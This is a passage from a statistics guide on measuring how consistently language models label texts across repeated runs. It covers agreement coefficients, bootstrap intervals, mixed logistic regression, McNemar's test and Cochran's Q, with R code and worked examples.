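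*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement. It divides the disagreement found in the data ($D_o$) by the amount that chance alone would produce ($D_e$), and subtracts the result from 1:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For two runs and a yes/no label, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short form:

$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\frac{o_{01}}{n_0\,n_1}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of labels, $o_{01}$ is the number of items whose two labels differ, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of "no" and "yes" labels. In the condescension example, the formula gives 1 − 1,999 × 120 / (1,280 × 720), which is again 0.74.

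Alpha is nearly identical to Fleiss' kappa, apart from a correction for small samples. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two people agree on six of ten yes/no items. Alpha is 0.095 and Fleiss' kappa would be 0.048. With 1,000 items the two differ only in the fourth decimal place. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, states that alpha equals Cohen's kappa for two annotators with complete data. That is close enough for most purposes, but alpha strictly approaches Fleiss' kappa as the number of items grows.

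Alpha accepts items with different numbers of labels, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others, so that ratings of 4 and 5 count as a smaller difference than ratings of 1 and 7. Krippendorff calculates alpha for one small table of labels and gets 0.74 if all mismatches count equally, 0.82 if the labels are treated as ranks, and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced points on a scale. A report of alpha should therefore name the distance measure used to weight disagreements. For numerical ratings, the intraclass correlation is a common alternative.

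### When the label is rare

Now suppose the collection contains very few condescending replies:

| | Run 2: yes | Run 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: yes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Run 1: no | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Agreement rises to 98%, but kappa falls to 0.49. Two runs that each labeled a random 2% of the replies "yes" would agree on 96.1% of them, which leaves little room for the observed agreement to exceed chance. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this behavior is a flaw in kappa.

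Critics find the result absurd. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* describes doctors' long-standing unhappiness with a coefficient that can be low when agreement is high. One of the questions those doctors ask is "Would I obtain the same result if I repeated the assessment?", and for a randomly chosen reply the answer here is yes, 98% of the time. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a replacement, *AC1*. It has the same form as kappa, but for a yes/no label it replaces the chance agreement with

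$$\gamma = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the average share of "yes". In the rare-label table $\gamma$ is 0.039 and AC1 is 0.98. In the original table AC1 is 0.78, close to kappa.

AC1 is often higher than kappa on the same data. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, covers four pairs of raters diagnosing a personality disorder, with agreement between 88% and 100%. Kappa was 0.57, 0.60, 0.74 and 1.00, and AC1 was 0.76, 0.84, 0.82 and 1.00. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends an alternative such as AC1 whenever one outcome makes up more than 60% of the cases. That rule would exclude kappa even for the original condescension table, where 64% of the labels are "no".

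Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, defend kappa by arguing that the same agreement rate should count for less when one label dominates. If two raters each say "yes" 90% of the time, the lowest agreement they can have is 80%, where kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. They also show that AC1 can be close to 1 when the two sets of ratings are unrelated. A model that called a random 2% of the replies condescending in each run would get an AC1 of about 0.96.

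Gwet derived AC1 by assuming that raters toss a coin on some items and are certain about the rest. This is a reasonable model of repeated runs, where flips tend to cluster on borderline items. But AC1 estimates the share of items decided by coin toss as $4\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the label's frequency. For the original condescension table this gives 92%, although a flip rate of 12% implies only 24%. With repeated runs, the researcher can measure the instability directly instead of estimating it from $\pi$.

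Most of the argument can be settled with a simpler figure, the share of replies labelled "yes" in run 1 that are labelled "yes" again in run 2. The table below compares the two examples with a third, in which the researcher adds 9,000 obviously harmless replies to the original collection and the model labels all of them "no" in both runs.

| | Original example | Rare label | Original plus 9,000 clear "no" replies |
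|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 88% | 98% | 98.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| "Yes" labels that recur | 83% | 50% | 83% |
| "No" labels that recur | 91% | 99% | 99% |

Condescending replies are rare in both of the last two columns, but kappa is low only where half of the "yes" labels fail to recur. When a label is very rare, kappa nearly equals the share of those labels that recur. A kappa of 0.49 therefore matters to anyone who plans to read the flagged replies, count them by author or train another model on them, because a rerun would replace half of them. It matters much less to someone who only wants the overall percentage, which is 2% in both runs.

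The table also shows a weakness of kappa. Kappa went from 0.74 in the first column to 0.83 in the third, even though the model treated the original 1,000 replies identically in both. Two kappas from collections with different shares of condescending replies are not directly comparable, and neither are a kappa and an AC1 from the same collection. Hida and colleagues chose AC1 because the papers worth including were rare in some of their reviews. They used it only to compare conditions and did not sort the values into grades such as "good". The safest practice is to print the two-by-two table, from which readers can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

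### Intervals that resample items

Any of these coefficients would come out somewhat differently with another 1,000 replies, so each needs a confidence interval. The usual method is the *bootstrap*, which imitates drawing new samples by resampling the existing data. The researcher draws 1,000 replies at random from the 1,000 in the table, returning each one after drawing it, so some replies appear twice or more and others not at all. Each reply keeps its labels from every run. The researcher calculates kappa on this new sample, repeats the procedure at least a thousand times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For the original example, that range is about 0.70 to 0.78. For the rare label, the kappa of 0.49 is a very rough estimate, with a range of about 0.3 to 0.7, because only 30 replies ever received a "yes".

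The bootstrap must draw whole items, not single rows of the table of stored labels. Resampling rows separates labels of the same reply and treats them as independent evidence. Zapf, Castell and colleagues, in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (2016), tested the alternatives on simulated data where the true value was known. Krippendorff's own bootstrap for alpha does not keep each item's labels together, and with 100 items its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time. When they drew whole items, the intervals for both Fleiss' kappa and alpha contained it close to 95% of the time, especially with 200 items. The standard formula for Fleiss' kappa intervals, which needs no resampling, usually gave intervals that were too narrow, and they advise against using it.

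They also deleted labels at random. With half the labels missing, alpha stayed accurate, while Fleiss' kappa, which can use only complete items, was off by more than 20%. This is an advantage when some outputs are unusable, but models do not produce unusable outputs at random. In the German survey study, nearly all of GPT-4o's failures to choose a category occurred on one kind of answer. Alpha can't correct for this, so the researcher still has to report the failures separately.

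If the model labelled six replies per prompt, the six labels may influence one another, so the researcher should resample whole groups of six. Hida and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals may be too narrow for this reason. An interval from resampled items also covers only the variation expected with other items, so it does not account for the possibility that a third run, on a busier day, would agree less well with the first two.

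### Each category and subgroup separately

An overall coefficient can hide a category that the model labels unreliably. In the study of software reports, all three runs agreed on 94.1% of the bugs caused by a project's own code and 91.9% of the reports that described no bug, but on only 80.1% of the bugs with outside causes. The models also misclassified these bugs most often. Gwet designed a coefficient to replace kappa, but his *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) describes chance-corrected coefficients as broad summaries and suggests calculating agreement for particular categories when those are what matter.

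Gupta and colleagues could sort their reports by class because experts had already labelled them. A researcher without expert labels can instead use the share of "yes" labels that recur and the share of "no" labels that recur, as in the table above. The same calculation works for each label when there are more than two.

Subgroups of the texts need the same treatment. Suppose 300 of the original 1,000 replies answer complaints and 700 answer routine questions:

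| | Both yes | Both no | Flipped | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints (300) | 170 | 50 | 80 | 73% | 0.37 |
| Routine questions (700) | 130 | 530 | 40 | 94% | 0.83 |
| All replies (1,000) | 300 | 580 | 120 | 88% | 0.74 |

A study of how staff answer angry customers would rely almost entirely on the unstable labels, and the overall kappa of 0.74 would not show this. The researcher should check agreement within each group that the study will compare or draw conclusions about, and should list these groups before looking at the results. With many small groups, some will look unstable by chance, so each group's figure needs its own interval.

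Real differences between groups can be large. Hida and colleagues reported five systematic reviews separately, and the share of Llama's decisions that changed when they grouped the papers ranged from 5.6% to 26.7%. Texts can also be divided by difficulty. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had models label texts from published studies with 64 versions of a prompt. It measured the variation for each text with Gini impurity, the chance that two labels drawn at random from the 64 differ, which is almost the same as a flip rate. The variation was generally higher for texts on which human coders disagreed. Because the experiment changed the wording of the prompt, it does not prove that plain reruns follow the same pattern. If human labels exist for even part of the collection, comparing the flip rate on contested and uncontested texts takes only a few minutes.

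### Following alpha as the runs accumulate

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026) recalculate alpha after each new run, whereas the figures so far describe a finished set of runs. They first released this method in 2024 and describe it in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*. They ran the same prompt 30 times on up to 500 items for each of twelve labelling tasks, using GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.1. The tasks included judging the tone of news articles, spotting populist language in senators' tweets and guessing how a voter described in a short profile had voted.

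Barrie and colleagues calculate two versions of the agreement score, alpha. *Cumulative* alpha uses every run so far. Adding runs should make it more precise without pushing it up or down, so the researcher can stop when it settles. They note the run from which it stays within 0.01 of its final value. *Adjacent-run* alpha compares each run only with the one before it, which is useful for detecting unannounced model updates. If the provider replaced the model between runs 12 and 13, adjacent-run alpha would drop for that pair and then recover, while cumulative alpha would change gradually and show much less exactly when the replacement happened.

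On most tasks, cumulative alpha quickly settled at a high value. The clearest exception was guessing votes from profiles that left out the voter's political views and so gave the model little relevant information. The estimates for populist tweets and short news articles were also slow to settle. Rating the ideology of party manifestos from 1 to 10 was among the most stable tasks, even though it had ten possible answers.

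Low scores sometimes came mostly from malformed outputs, not from the model changing its labels between runs. When Barrie and colleagues removed answers in the wrong format from a task on voters' most important issue, its scores rose sharply. The same filter made little difference to scores on the vote-guessing task. Barrie and colleagues treat an alpha of about 0.8 as a reference point, not as a pass mark.

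The confidence intervals are the weak part of the method. According to the paper's appendix, the software resamples rows, so a resample can contain two copies of the same label. If the software counts the copies as separate labels, as the appendix implies, they always agree. With only two runs, half the pairs of labels drawn for an item are copies. This halves the observed disagreement on average and would give the condescension example an alpha near 0.87 instead of 0.74. The software can report the average over the resamples as its estimate, so adjacent-run scores may be too high. With 30 runs, only one pair in 30 is a copy, and the cumulative estimate hardly changes. Its interval is still too narrow, because every resample contains nearly the same items in nearly the same proportions. A researcher can keep the two curves but calculate alpha directly from the labels and resample whole items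 for the intervals.

Most projects need fewer than thirty runs for a single overall figure, but thirty runs suit a long project, where regularly relabelling a fixed set extends both curves.

The other half of the method tests reworded prompts. A separate program writes ten paraphrases of the researcher's prompt, the model labels the items with each version, and alpha measures the agreement among the versions. On several tasks alpha fell below 0.8 even when the paraphrases stayed close to the original. This alpha measures sensitivity to the design, so high agreement on repeated runs doesn't guarantee high agreement across paraphrases. Barrie and colleagues estimate that a scaled-down version of their checks costs between about $3 and $150.

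*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) measures the same kind of stability with simpler statistics. It calculates pairwise agreement between reworded prompts, without correcting for chance, and examines both the average and the variation between pairs. The labels varied substantially on an interpretive task and were more stable on one that relied on factual knowledge. Taking a majority vote across the prompts made the labels much more reproducible.

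## Testing for a difference between runs with mixed logistic regression

A statistical test shows how often chance alone would produce a net shift as large as the one between two runs. Suppose two runs over 1,000 customer-support replies give this table:

| | Run 2: yes | Run 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: yes | 300 | 40 | 340 |
| Run 1: no | 80 | 580 | 660 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

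The flip rate is 12%, as in the earlier example where 60 labels flipped each way. Here, 80 labels flipped from no to yes and 40 from yes to no, so the share of replies labeled condescending rose from 34% to 38%.

### The regression

Let $p_{ir}$ be the probability that the language model labels item $i$ "yes" in run $r$. The mixed logistic regression is

$$\log\frac{p_{ir}}{1-p_{ir}} = \alpha + \beta_r + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

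The constant $\alpha$ is the log-odds of "yes" in run 1 for an item with an average baseline. The run term $\beta_r$ is the amount run $r$ adds to the log-odds of every item, and $\beta_1$ is zero because run 1 is the reference. The random intercept $u_i$ is item $i$'s baseline. The regression assumes that these baselines follow a normal distribution and estimates its variance, $\sigma^2$.

Plain logistic regression leaves out $u_i$ and treats the 2,000 rows as 2,000 unrelated replies. For this table it gives a p-value of 0.06, while the mixed regression gives about 0.0002. The plain regression is wrong because it ignores that both runs covered the same replies. The difference of 4 percentage points has a standard error of 1.1 points with this pairing, but would have one of 2.1 points if the runs had covered different replies.

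If the researcher compares complaints with routine questions, plain regression treats repeated replies to the same item as independent and overstates the evidence. This is the usual warning about pseudoreplication, that it makes p-values too small. If the researcher compares runs, plain regression understates the evidence instead. The documentation for the language model evaluation tool from tidyverse, a family of R packages, notes that ignoring the correlation within items can hide a real difference.

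$\sigma^2$ measures how much the labels depend on the item. Analysts usually compare it with 3.29 ($\pi^2/3$), the fixed variance that logistic regression assigns to the randomness of a single label. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tests how models respond to pressure to change their answers, the item variance was 2.745, so items accounted for 2.745/(2.745 + 3.29), or 45%, of the variation on the log-odds scale. In the condescension table, $\sigma^2$ is about 39 and the share is 92%, because 880 of the 1,000 replies got the same label twice.

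### From two fits to a p-value

The *likelihood-ratio test* has four steps.

1. Fit the regression without the run term. The best log-likelihood is −1,014.74.
2. Fit it again with the run term. The best log-likelihood is −1,007.95.
3. Double the difference, which gives 13.59.
4. Compare the result with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of runs minus one.

The fourth step is needed because adding a term never lowers the best likelihood. Even if the runs did not differ, the run term would fit some of the noise. The chi-squared distribution describes how large the doubled gain in log-likelihood would be in that case. With two runs and one degree of freedom, the doubled gain would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and 13.59 about 0.02% of the time. Three runs need two run terms, so the 5% threshold rises to 5.99.

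### The commands and their output

The R package lme4 fits these regressions with the function `glmer`. It needs the layout with one row per item and run, and a column that contains 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

```r
library(lme4)
d$run  <- factor(d$run)
d$item <- factor(d$item)

m0 <- glmer(yes ~ 1   + (1 | item), data = d, family = binomial, nAGQ = 25)
m1 <- glmer(yes ~ run + (1 | item), data = d, family = binomial, nAGQ = 25)

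anova(m0, m1)
```

The term `(1 | item)` is the random intercept, and `family = binomial` specifies logistic regression. The `factor(d$run)` line matters most with three or more runs. Without it, R treats the run numbers as quantities and tests only for a steady rise or fall from the first run to the last. `nAGQ = 25` makes the calculation more accurate than the default, which is a poor choice for this table for reasons explained below. Both fits must use the same rows, so the researcher should remove or recode unusable outputs before fitting.

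Apart from rounding, `anova` should print these figures:

| | npar | AIC | BIC | logLik | Chisq | Df | Pr(>Chisq) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m0 | 2 | 2033.5 | 2044.7 | −1014.7 | | | |
| m1 | 3 | 2021.9 | 2038.7 | −1007.9 | 13.59 | 1 | 0.0002 |

`npar` is the number of estimated quantities, which are $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ in the first row and also $\beta_2$ in the second. `logLik` is the log-likelihood. AIC and BIC are minus twice the log-likelihood plus a penalty for each estimated quantity, and a lower value is better. Both are lower for the regression with the run term. `Chisq` is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods, `Df` is the degrees of freedom and `Pr(>Chisq)` is the p-value.

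The command `summary(m1)` gives the size and direction of the difference, which the `anova` table does not show. The `run2` line has an estimate of 0.69 with a standard error of 0.19. The exponential of 0.69 is 2.0, so the odds of a "yes" for any given reply are twice as high in run 2, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 2.9. The `(Intercept)` estimate is about −2.7, which means that a reply with an average baseline has a 6% chance of "yes" in run 1. The `item` line gives the variance of the baselines across replies, about 39, and its square root, about 6.2. The p-value of 0.0003 for `run2` comes from the *Wald test*, which divides the estimate by its standard error. This p-value is usually close to the one from the likelihood-ratio test, but it is less reliable when the estimates are extreme.

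### Why only the flipped replies matter

For a single reply, compare the probabilities of the two kinds of flip:

$$\frac{P(\text{no, then yes})}{P(\text{yes, then no})} = \frac{(1-p_{i1})\,p_{i2}}{p_{i1}\,(1-p_{i2})} = e^{\beta_2}$$

A flip from no to yes is $e^{\beta_2}$ times as likely as a flip from yes to no, whether the reply is borderline or nearly certain, because the reply's baseline cancels out of the ratio. The estimate of $e^{\beta_2}$ is therefore 80/40, or 2.0, and it does not depend on the assumption that the baselines follow a normal distribution.

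If the runs did not differ, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test asks whether 80 heads in 120 tosses are compatible with a fair coin, and the likelihood-ratio statistic can be calculated by hand:

$$2\left[80\ln\frac{80}{60} + 40\ln\frac{40}{60}\right] = 13.59$$

The 880 replies with matching labels do not affect the statistic. Adding 9,000 harmless replies that get "no" in both runs would leave it at 13.59 but shrink the overall shift from 4 points to 0.4.

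*McNemar's test*, an older test for paired yes/no data, uses the same information. Its statistic is the squared difference between the counts of the two kinds of flip, divided by the total number of flips. Here it is $(80-40)^2/120$, or 13.33, with a p-value of 0.0003. R's `mcnemar.test` applies a small correction by default and gives 12.68. When there are few flips, the exact version is the better choice, since it calculates the coin-toss probability directly. For two runs and a yes/no label, McNemar's test checks for the same difference as the mixed regression, without the risk of fitting problems.

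*Cochran's Q* extends McNemar's test to three or more runs. If $C_r$ is the number of "yes" labels in run $r$, $\bar C$ is the average of these counts, and $L_i$ is the number of "yes" labels that item $i$ received in $R$ runs, then

$$Q = \frac{R(R-1)\sum_r (C_r-\bar C)^2}{\sum_i L_i(R-L_i)}$$

A reply with the same label in every run adds zero to the denominator, so again only replies with mixed labels affect Q. Suppose three runs on 1,000 replies give 350, 357 and 373 "yes" labels, and 160 of the replies have mixed labels. The squared deviations from the average of 360 sum to 278, and each mixed reply adds 2 to the denominator. Q is therefore 6 × 278/320, or 5.2. With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.07.

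Cochran's Q, like the coin toss, relies on the idea that if the runs do not differ, an item with one "yes" in three runs is equally likely to have received it in any of them. With hundreds of items, Q and the likelihood-ratio test normally lead to the same conclusion. The mixed regression is still useful when some labels are missing, since Q can only use items with a label from every run, and when the researcher wants to add other terms, such as the type of reply.

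### Twice the odds, but only four points

An odds ratio of 2.0 sounds far larger than a change from 34% to 38%. Both figures are correct. The odds ratio describes what happens to a single reply, and the percentages describe the whole collection. This is the effect of doubling the odds at different baselines:

| Chance of "yes" in run 1 | Chance of "yes" in run 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 18.2% |
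| 50% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 94.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.95% |

Doubling the odds changes the probability a lot for replies in the middle of the table but very little for those near the ends. Most replies are near the ends, so the average probability rises by only 4 percentage points. The odds ratio calculated from the overall percentages is 1.19.

The same gap appears in published results. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that call a language model several times with a single call. On programming problems, letting the model criticise and revise its own answer raised accuracy from 61.5% to 66.1%. The odds ratio was 1.90 in the mixed regression but 1.22 when calculated from the percentages alone. On mathematics problems, choosing the best of three attempts raised accuracy from 87.9% to 90.5%, and the corresponding odds ratios were 2.68 and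 1.31. A reader who sees only the larger odds ratio will overestimate the practical benefit, so a report on repeated runs should give the percentage for each run beside the odds ratio.

A plain logistic regression with items as fixed effects overstates the run effect because it estimates a separate baseline for each reply. With two runs, it estimates 1,000 baselines from two labels each, which doubles the run effect on the log-odds scale and gives an odds ratio of 4.0. *Conditional logistic regression*, which R provides as `clogit` in the survival package, avoids this by comparing labels only within each item. For this table it gives exactly 2.0 and 13.59.

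### Run as a fixed or a random effect

The regression above treats run as a fixed effect, because the question is whether these particular runs differ. A researcher may instead want to know how much the rate of "yes" labels varies from run to run in general, including runs that nobody has done yet. In that case run becomes a second random effect:

```r
m2 <- glmer(yes ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | run), data = d, family = binomial)
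```

The regression now estimates a variance $\tau^2$ for the runs instead of a separate effect for each run, and the null hypothesis is that $\tau^2$ is zero.

The usual p-value, from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, is too large for this test because a variance cannot be negative. When the runs do not differ, the best estimate of the variance between runs is often exactly zero, and adding the run effect then does not improve the likelihood. With many runs, the estimate is zero about half the time, and the standard correction is to halve the p-value. A statistic of 3.0 then gives 0.04 instead of 0.08. With three runs, the estimate would be zero about 78% of the time, so even the halved p-value is too large. A simulation gives a better p-value. The researcher generates several hundred sets of labels from the regression without the run effect and fits both regressions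 to each set. The p-value is the proportion of sets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one.

Halving the p-value matters only when the result is close to the significance threshold. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether its regression needed a random intercept for items and got a statistic of 2,143.8 with one degree of freedom, so large that halving the p-value does not change the conclusion.

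A more serious problem is that a few runs give a very imprecise estimate of the variance between runs. Even if the run-to-run differences could be measured perfectly, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation from three runs would extend from about half the estimate to six times it. With two to five runs, it is better to keep run as a fixed effect. A random effect becomes worthwhile with as many runs as Barrie and colleagues (30) or Wang and Wang (50) used.

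*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports a test of this kind. Language models rated the acceptability of actions in moral dilemmas from 1 to 7, with each dilemma presented repeatedly. Adding a random intercept for repetition to a regression that already had one for dilemma gave a test statistic of 0.00 and raised the AIC from 38,759.18 to 38,761.18. The AIC adds a penalty of 2 for each extra parameter, so the new term did not improve the fit, and the overall level of the ratings showed no sign of varying between repetitions. A regression that let the ratings of each dilemma drift in their own direction fit much better, with an AIC about 107 lower. A test for an overall run effect would miss that kind of change.

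The random effects should match how the researcher collected the data. In this design, each run covers every reply, so runs and items are *crossed*. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) simulated social media use in ten separate runs for each of 100 statements, and each run produced several ratings. Run 1 for one statement is unrelated to run 1 for another, so the analysis *nests* runs within statements. Nesting would fail with a single yes/no label per item and run, because the regression could not distinguish the run effect from the randomness of the label.

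### When the fit fails

Mixed logistic regression is unusually hard to fit to repeated labels, because most items get the same label every time. An item that is always "no" is compatible with any strongly negative baseline, whether −5 or −50, so the data barely limit how negative the baseline can be. If no label changes between runs, as in the two Mistral runs of the German survey study, the likelihood keeps rising as $\sigma^2$ grows and the regression has no solution. No test is needed in that case, because the runs are identical.

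If all the flips go the same way, the run effect has no finite estimate. Suppose 12 replies flip from no to yes and none flip back. The estimated odds ratio is infinite, and software will print a large number with an enormous standard error. The Wald test then gives a p-value near 1, although the evidence for a difference is strong. The likelihood-ratio statistic remains finite at 16.6, with a p-value of 0.00005. That p-value is too small for 12 flips, and the exact McNemar test gives 0.0005.

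The software's approximation of the likelihood can also distort the results. To calculate the likelihood, the software must average over all the baselines that each item might have. By default, `glmer` uses the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces this average with a bell curve fitted around the most likely baseline. For a reply with two "no" labels, the true curve is a long plateau that drops steeply where the baseline approaches zero, so a bell curve fits it badly. By a rough calculation for the table of 1,000 replies, the default gives an item standard deviation near 15 instead of 6.2 and an odds ratio nearer 3 than 2. The probabilities it assigns to the four possible pairs of labels add up to more than 100%. The setting `nAGQ = 25` evaluates the curve at 25 points per item and removes most of the error, but `glmer` allows it only with a single random intercept. The approximation improves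 as the number of labels per item grows, so it is much more reliable with ten runs than with two. With two or three runs, McNemar's test, Cochran's Q or `clogit` can confirm the result.

The software may also warn that the fit did not *converge*, meaning that the search for the best estimates stopped before it clearly reached the maximum of the likelihood. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) documented this problem in detail in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, where they retested a claim that language models do worse on school mathematics problems when the names and numbers change. For each of 20 language models, they fitted a regression with a random intercept per question, using 100 original questions with 50 variants of each. The variances of the question intercepts ranged from 5 to 17, and between 10% and 56% of the questions had all correct or all incorrect answers.

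Several fits did not converge, and five of the eight listed failures came from one model, gemma-2-2b. Refitting its regression for the original prompt with five different search methods gave estimated effects between −0.308 and −0.316. The share of unanimous questions did not explain the failures, since several other models had higher shares and converged. Trying several search methods is a sensible first response to a convergence warning (lme4 has a function for it, `allFit`), but a stable estimate does not guarantee a reliable standard error. For gemma-2-2b, the Wald test on the original fit was significant, while a bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.32.

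Długosz and colleagues based all their conclusions on the bootstrap. They resampled whole questions, refitted the regression 2,000 times and discarded the fits that gave warnings. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, two fewer than with the Wald test. For most models they kept more than 1,900 fits, but for gemma-2-2b they kept only 1,207. Discarding 40% of the fits could bias the result if the discarded samples differ from the others, so a report should give the number of fits kept. When Wald and bootstrap results disagree, the bootstrap is usually more trustworthy if it resamples items and most fits converge.

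Researchers should decide on a fallback before they see the results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) specifies two in advance. If one condition predicts the outcome perfectly, the analysis switches to a regression that penalises extreme estimates. If the mixed regression fails, it switches to *generalized estimating equations* (GEE), which adjust the standard errors for repeated measurements instead of giving units random intercepts. When comparing runs, switching to GEE can change the meaning of the estimate. A GEE without item terms estimates the odds ratio for the overall rate, which on the condescension table is 1.19 (interval 1.08 to 1.31) instead of 2.0. The p-value is still about 0.0002, so the conclusion about the runs would be the same, but a reader could mistake the smaller odds ratio for a weaker effect.

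### More than two labels

With more than two labels, the method depends on whether the labels have a natural order. For unordered labels, such as "complaint", "question" and "thanks", the simplest method is to test each label against all the others in a separate mixed regression. Three labels give three tests, so the p-values need a correction for multiple testing, such as multiplying each by three. These tests also show which labels changed. For a single test of two runs, the *Stuart–Maxwell test* extends McNemar's test to several labels and has one degree of freedom fewer than the number of labels. Mixed regressions for unordered labels also exist, but they are harder to fit because they estimate a separate set of item baselines for each label beyond the first.

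For ordered labels, such as "not condescending", "slightly" and "very", the *cumulative logit* regression is a better choice. It models the odds of exceeding each step of the scale and assumes that a run multiplies all of those odds by the same factor. The R package ordinal fits it with the function `clmm`:

```r
library(ordinal)
o0 <- clmm(rating ~ 1   + (1 | item), data = d)
o1 <- clmm(rating ~ run + (1 | item), data = d)
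anova(o0, o1)
```

The tidyverse documentation demonstrates the procedure on three language models that each answered 25 programming questions three times, with answers graded incorrect, partially correct or correct. It compares models rather than runs, but the commands have the same form. The p-value for a difference between the models was 0.86 with one pass through the questions, and 0.27 with all three passes and a random intercept for each question.

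### Published uses

Researchers have used these methods on language models for several years, though often to compare prompts or conditions instead of runs. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, an early study that does test repetition, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) asked ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Bard ten times each whether 40 English sentences were grammatical. Their regression for accuracy had a random intercept for each sentence. Adding a term for how often the sentence had already come up improved the fit (χ²(1) = 4.88, p = 0.027). The study is now mostly of historical interest because its models are old.

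The single degree of freedom shows that Dentella and colleagues entered repetition as a number, so they tested for a steady drift over the ten presentations. Entering it as a factor would have used nine degrees of freedom and tested for any difference between presentations. The fit improved much more (22.10 on five degrees of freedom) when they let the drift vary by model and type of sentence. ChatGPT-4 became more accurate on grammatical sentences, and ChatGPT-3.5 became less accurate on both types. Repetition had no detectable effect on how often an answer differed from the previous one.

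In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) used almost the same commands as the example above to test a different term. They gave 61 published medical cases to eight language models in 21 configurations. Each configuration diagnosed every case 20 times under each of three conditions: with no help, with an expert's notes, and with misleading notes that omitted the correct diagnosis. The regression had a term for the condition and a random intercept for each case, and a likelihood-ratio test compared the fits with and without the condition. Misleading notes made the correct diagnosis significantly less likely to appear in 14 of the 21 configurations, and the average drop across all 21 was 5.4 percentage points.

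Lopez and colleagues chose the likelihood-ratio test partly because it still works when a condition produces almost 0% or 100% correct answers, though they warn that the effect size is unstable under such conditions. Their regression treats the 20 repeats as interchangeable, so it does not test for differences between runs. It also assumes that the notes shift the log-odds by the same amount in every case. If the effect varies from case to case, the p-values are too small as evidence about new cases, because the 1,220 answers per condition come from only 61 cases.

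Gupta and colleagues' study of software problem reports contains the most direct test for differences between runs. They applied Cochran's Q to the three runs of each of their 18 combinations of model and prompt, and none showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. However, they first reduced each of the three labels to correct or incorrect, using the experts' classification, so the test can miss changes in the labels themselves. If a model changes its label for an outside bug from "own-code bug" to "no bug", both answers are wrong and the test does not detect the change. A shift towards one label can also correct some reports and make others wrong, leaving accuracy the same. Testing each label against the rest would detect such a shift and would not require expert labels.

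Gupta and colleagues also had few changed labels with which to detect a difference between runs. In each combination of model and prompt, between 12 and 79 of the 428 reports changed labels, and fewer changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. With so few changes, a difference between runs would be significant only if the changes were very one-sided.

The same limit applies to a test of label order in *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026). The study asked language models 396 yes/no questions three times each at temperature zero, and 331 of the questions (83.6%) got the same answer every time. It then reversed the answer options from "Yes/No" to "No/Yes" and found no significant shift in one direction with an exact McNemar test. The main analysis of order covers only the 331 stable questions, so that ordinary run-to-run variation is not mistaken for an effect of order. Only three of those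 answers changed. Even if all three had changed in the same direction, the exact p-value would have been 0.25, so the test could not have detected a shift on those questions.

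## What the run test misses

The likelihood-ratio test, McNemar's test and Cochran's Q all compare how often each run gives a label, not how often individual items change labels. Flips from yes to no cancel out flips from no to yes, so the tests may find no difference between two runs that disagree about hundreds of items.

### Flips in opposite directions

Here are three possible results of labelling 1,000 customer-support replies twice:

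| | Balanced flips | One-sided flips | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in both runs | 300 | 300 | 250 |
| Yes, then no | 60 | 40 | 250 |
| No, then yes | 60 | 80 | 250 |
| No in both runs | 580 | 580 | 250 |
| "Yes" labels in run 1 and run 2 | 36%, 36% | 34%, 38% | 50%, 50% |
| Flip rate | 12% | 12% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| p-value for the run effect | 1 | 0.0002 | 1 |

The labels in the first two columns are equally inconsistent, but only the second column has a significant run effect. In the third, the model picks one of two labels at random for each reply, with equal probability. These labels contain no information about the replies, yet the p-value is 1. A non-significant run effect therefore doesn't prove that the labels are stable. An equivalence test, which checks whether two rates differ by less than a chosen margin, has the same limitation because it also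 compares the runs' overall rates.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) includes a short derivation that shows why the run test can miss label changes that cancel out. The derivation is about whether a model's answers are correct, but it works for any yes/no label. Each reply scores +1 if its label changes from no to yes, −1 if it changes from yes to no, and 0 if it stays the same. The average score is the net shift, and the average squared score is the flip rate. The run test checks whether the average score differs from zero and uses the flip rate only to work out how much noise to expect.

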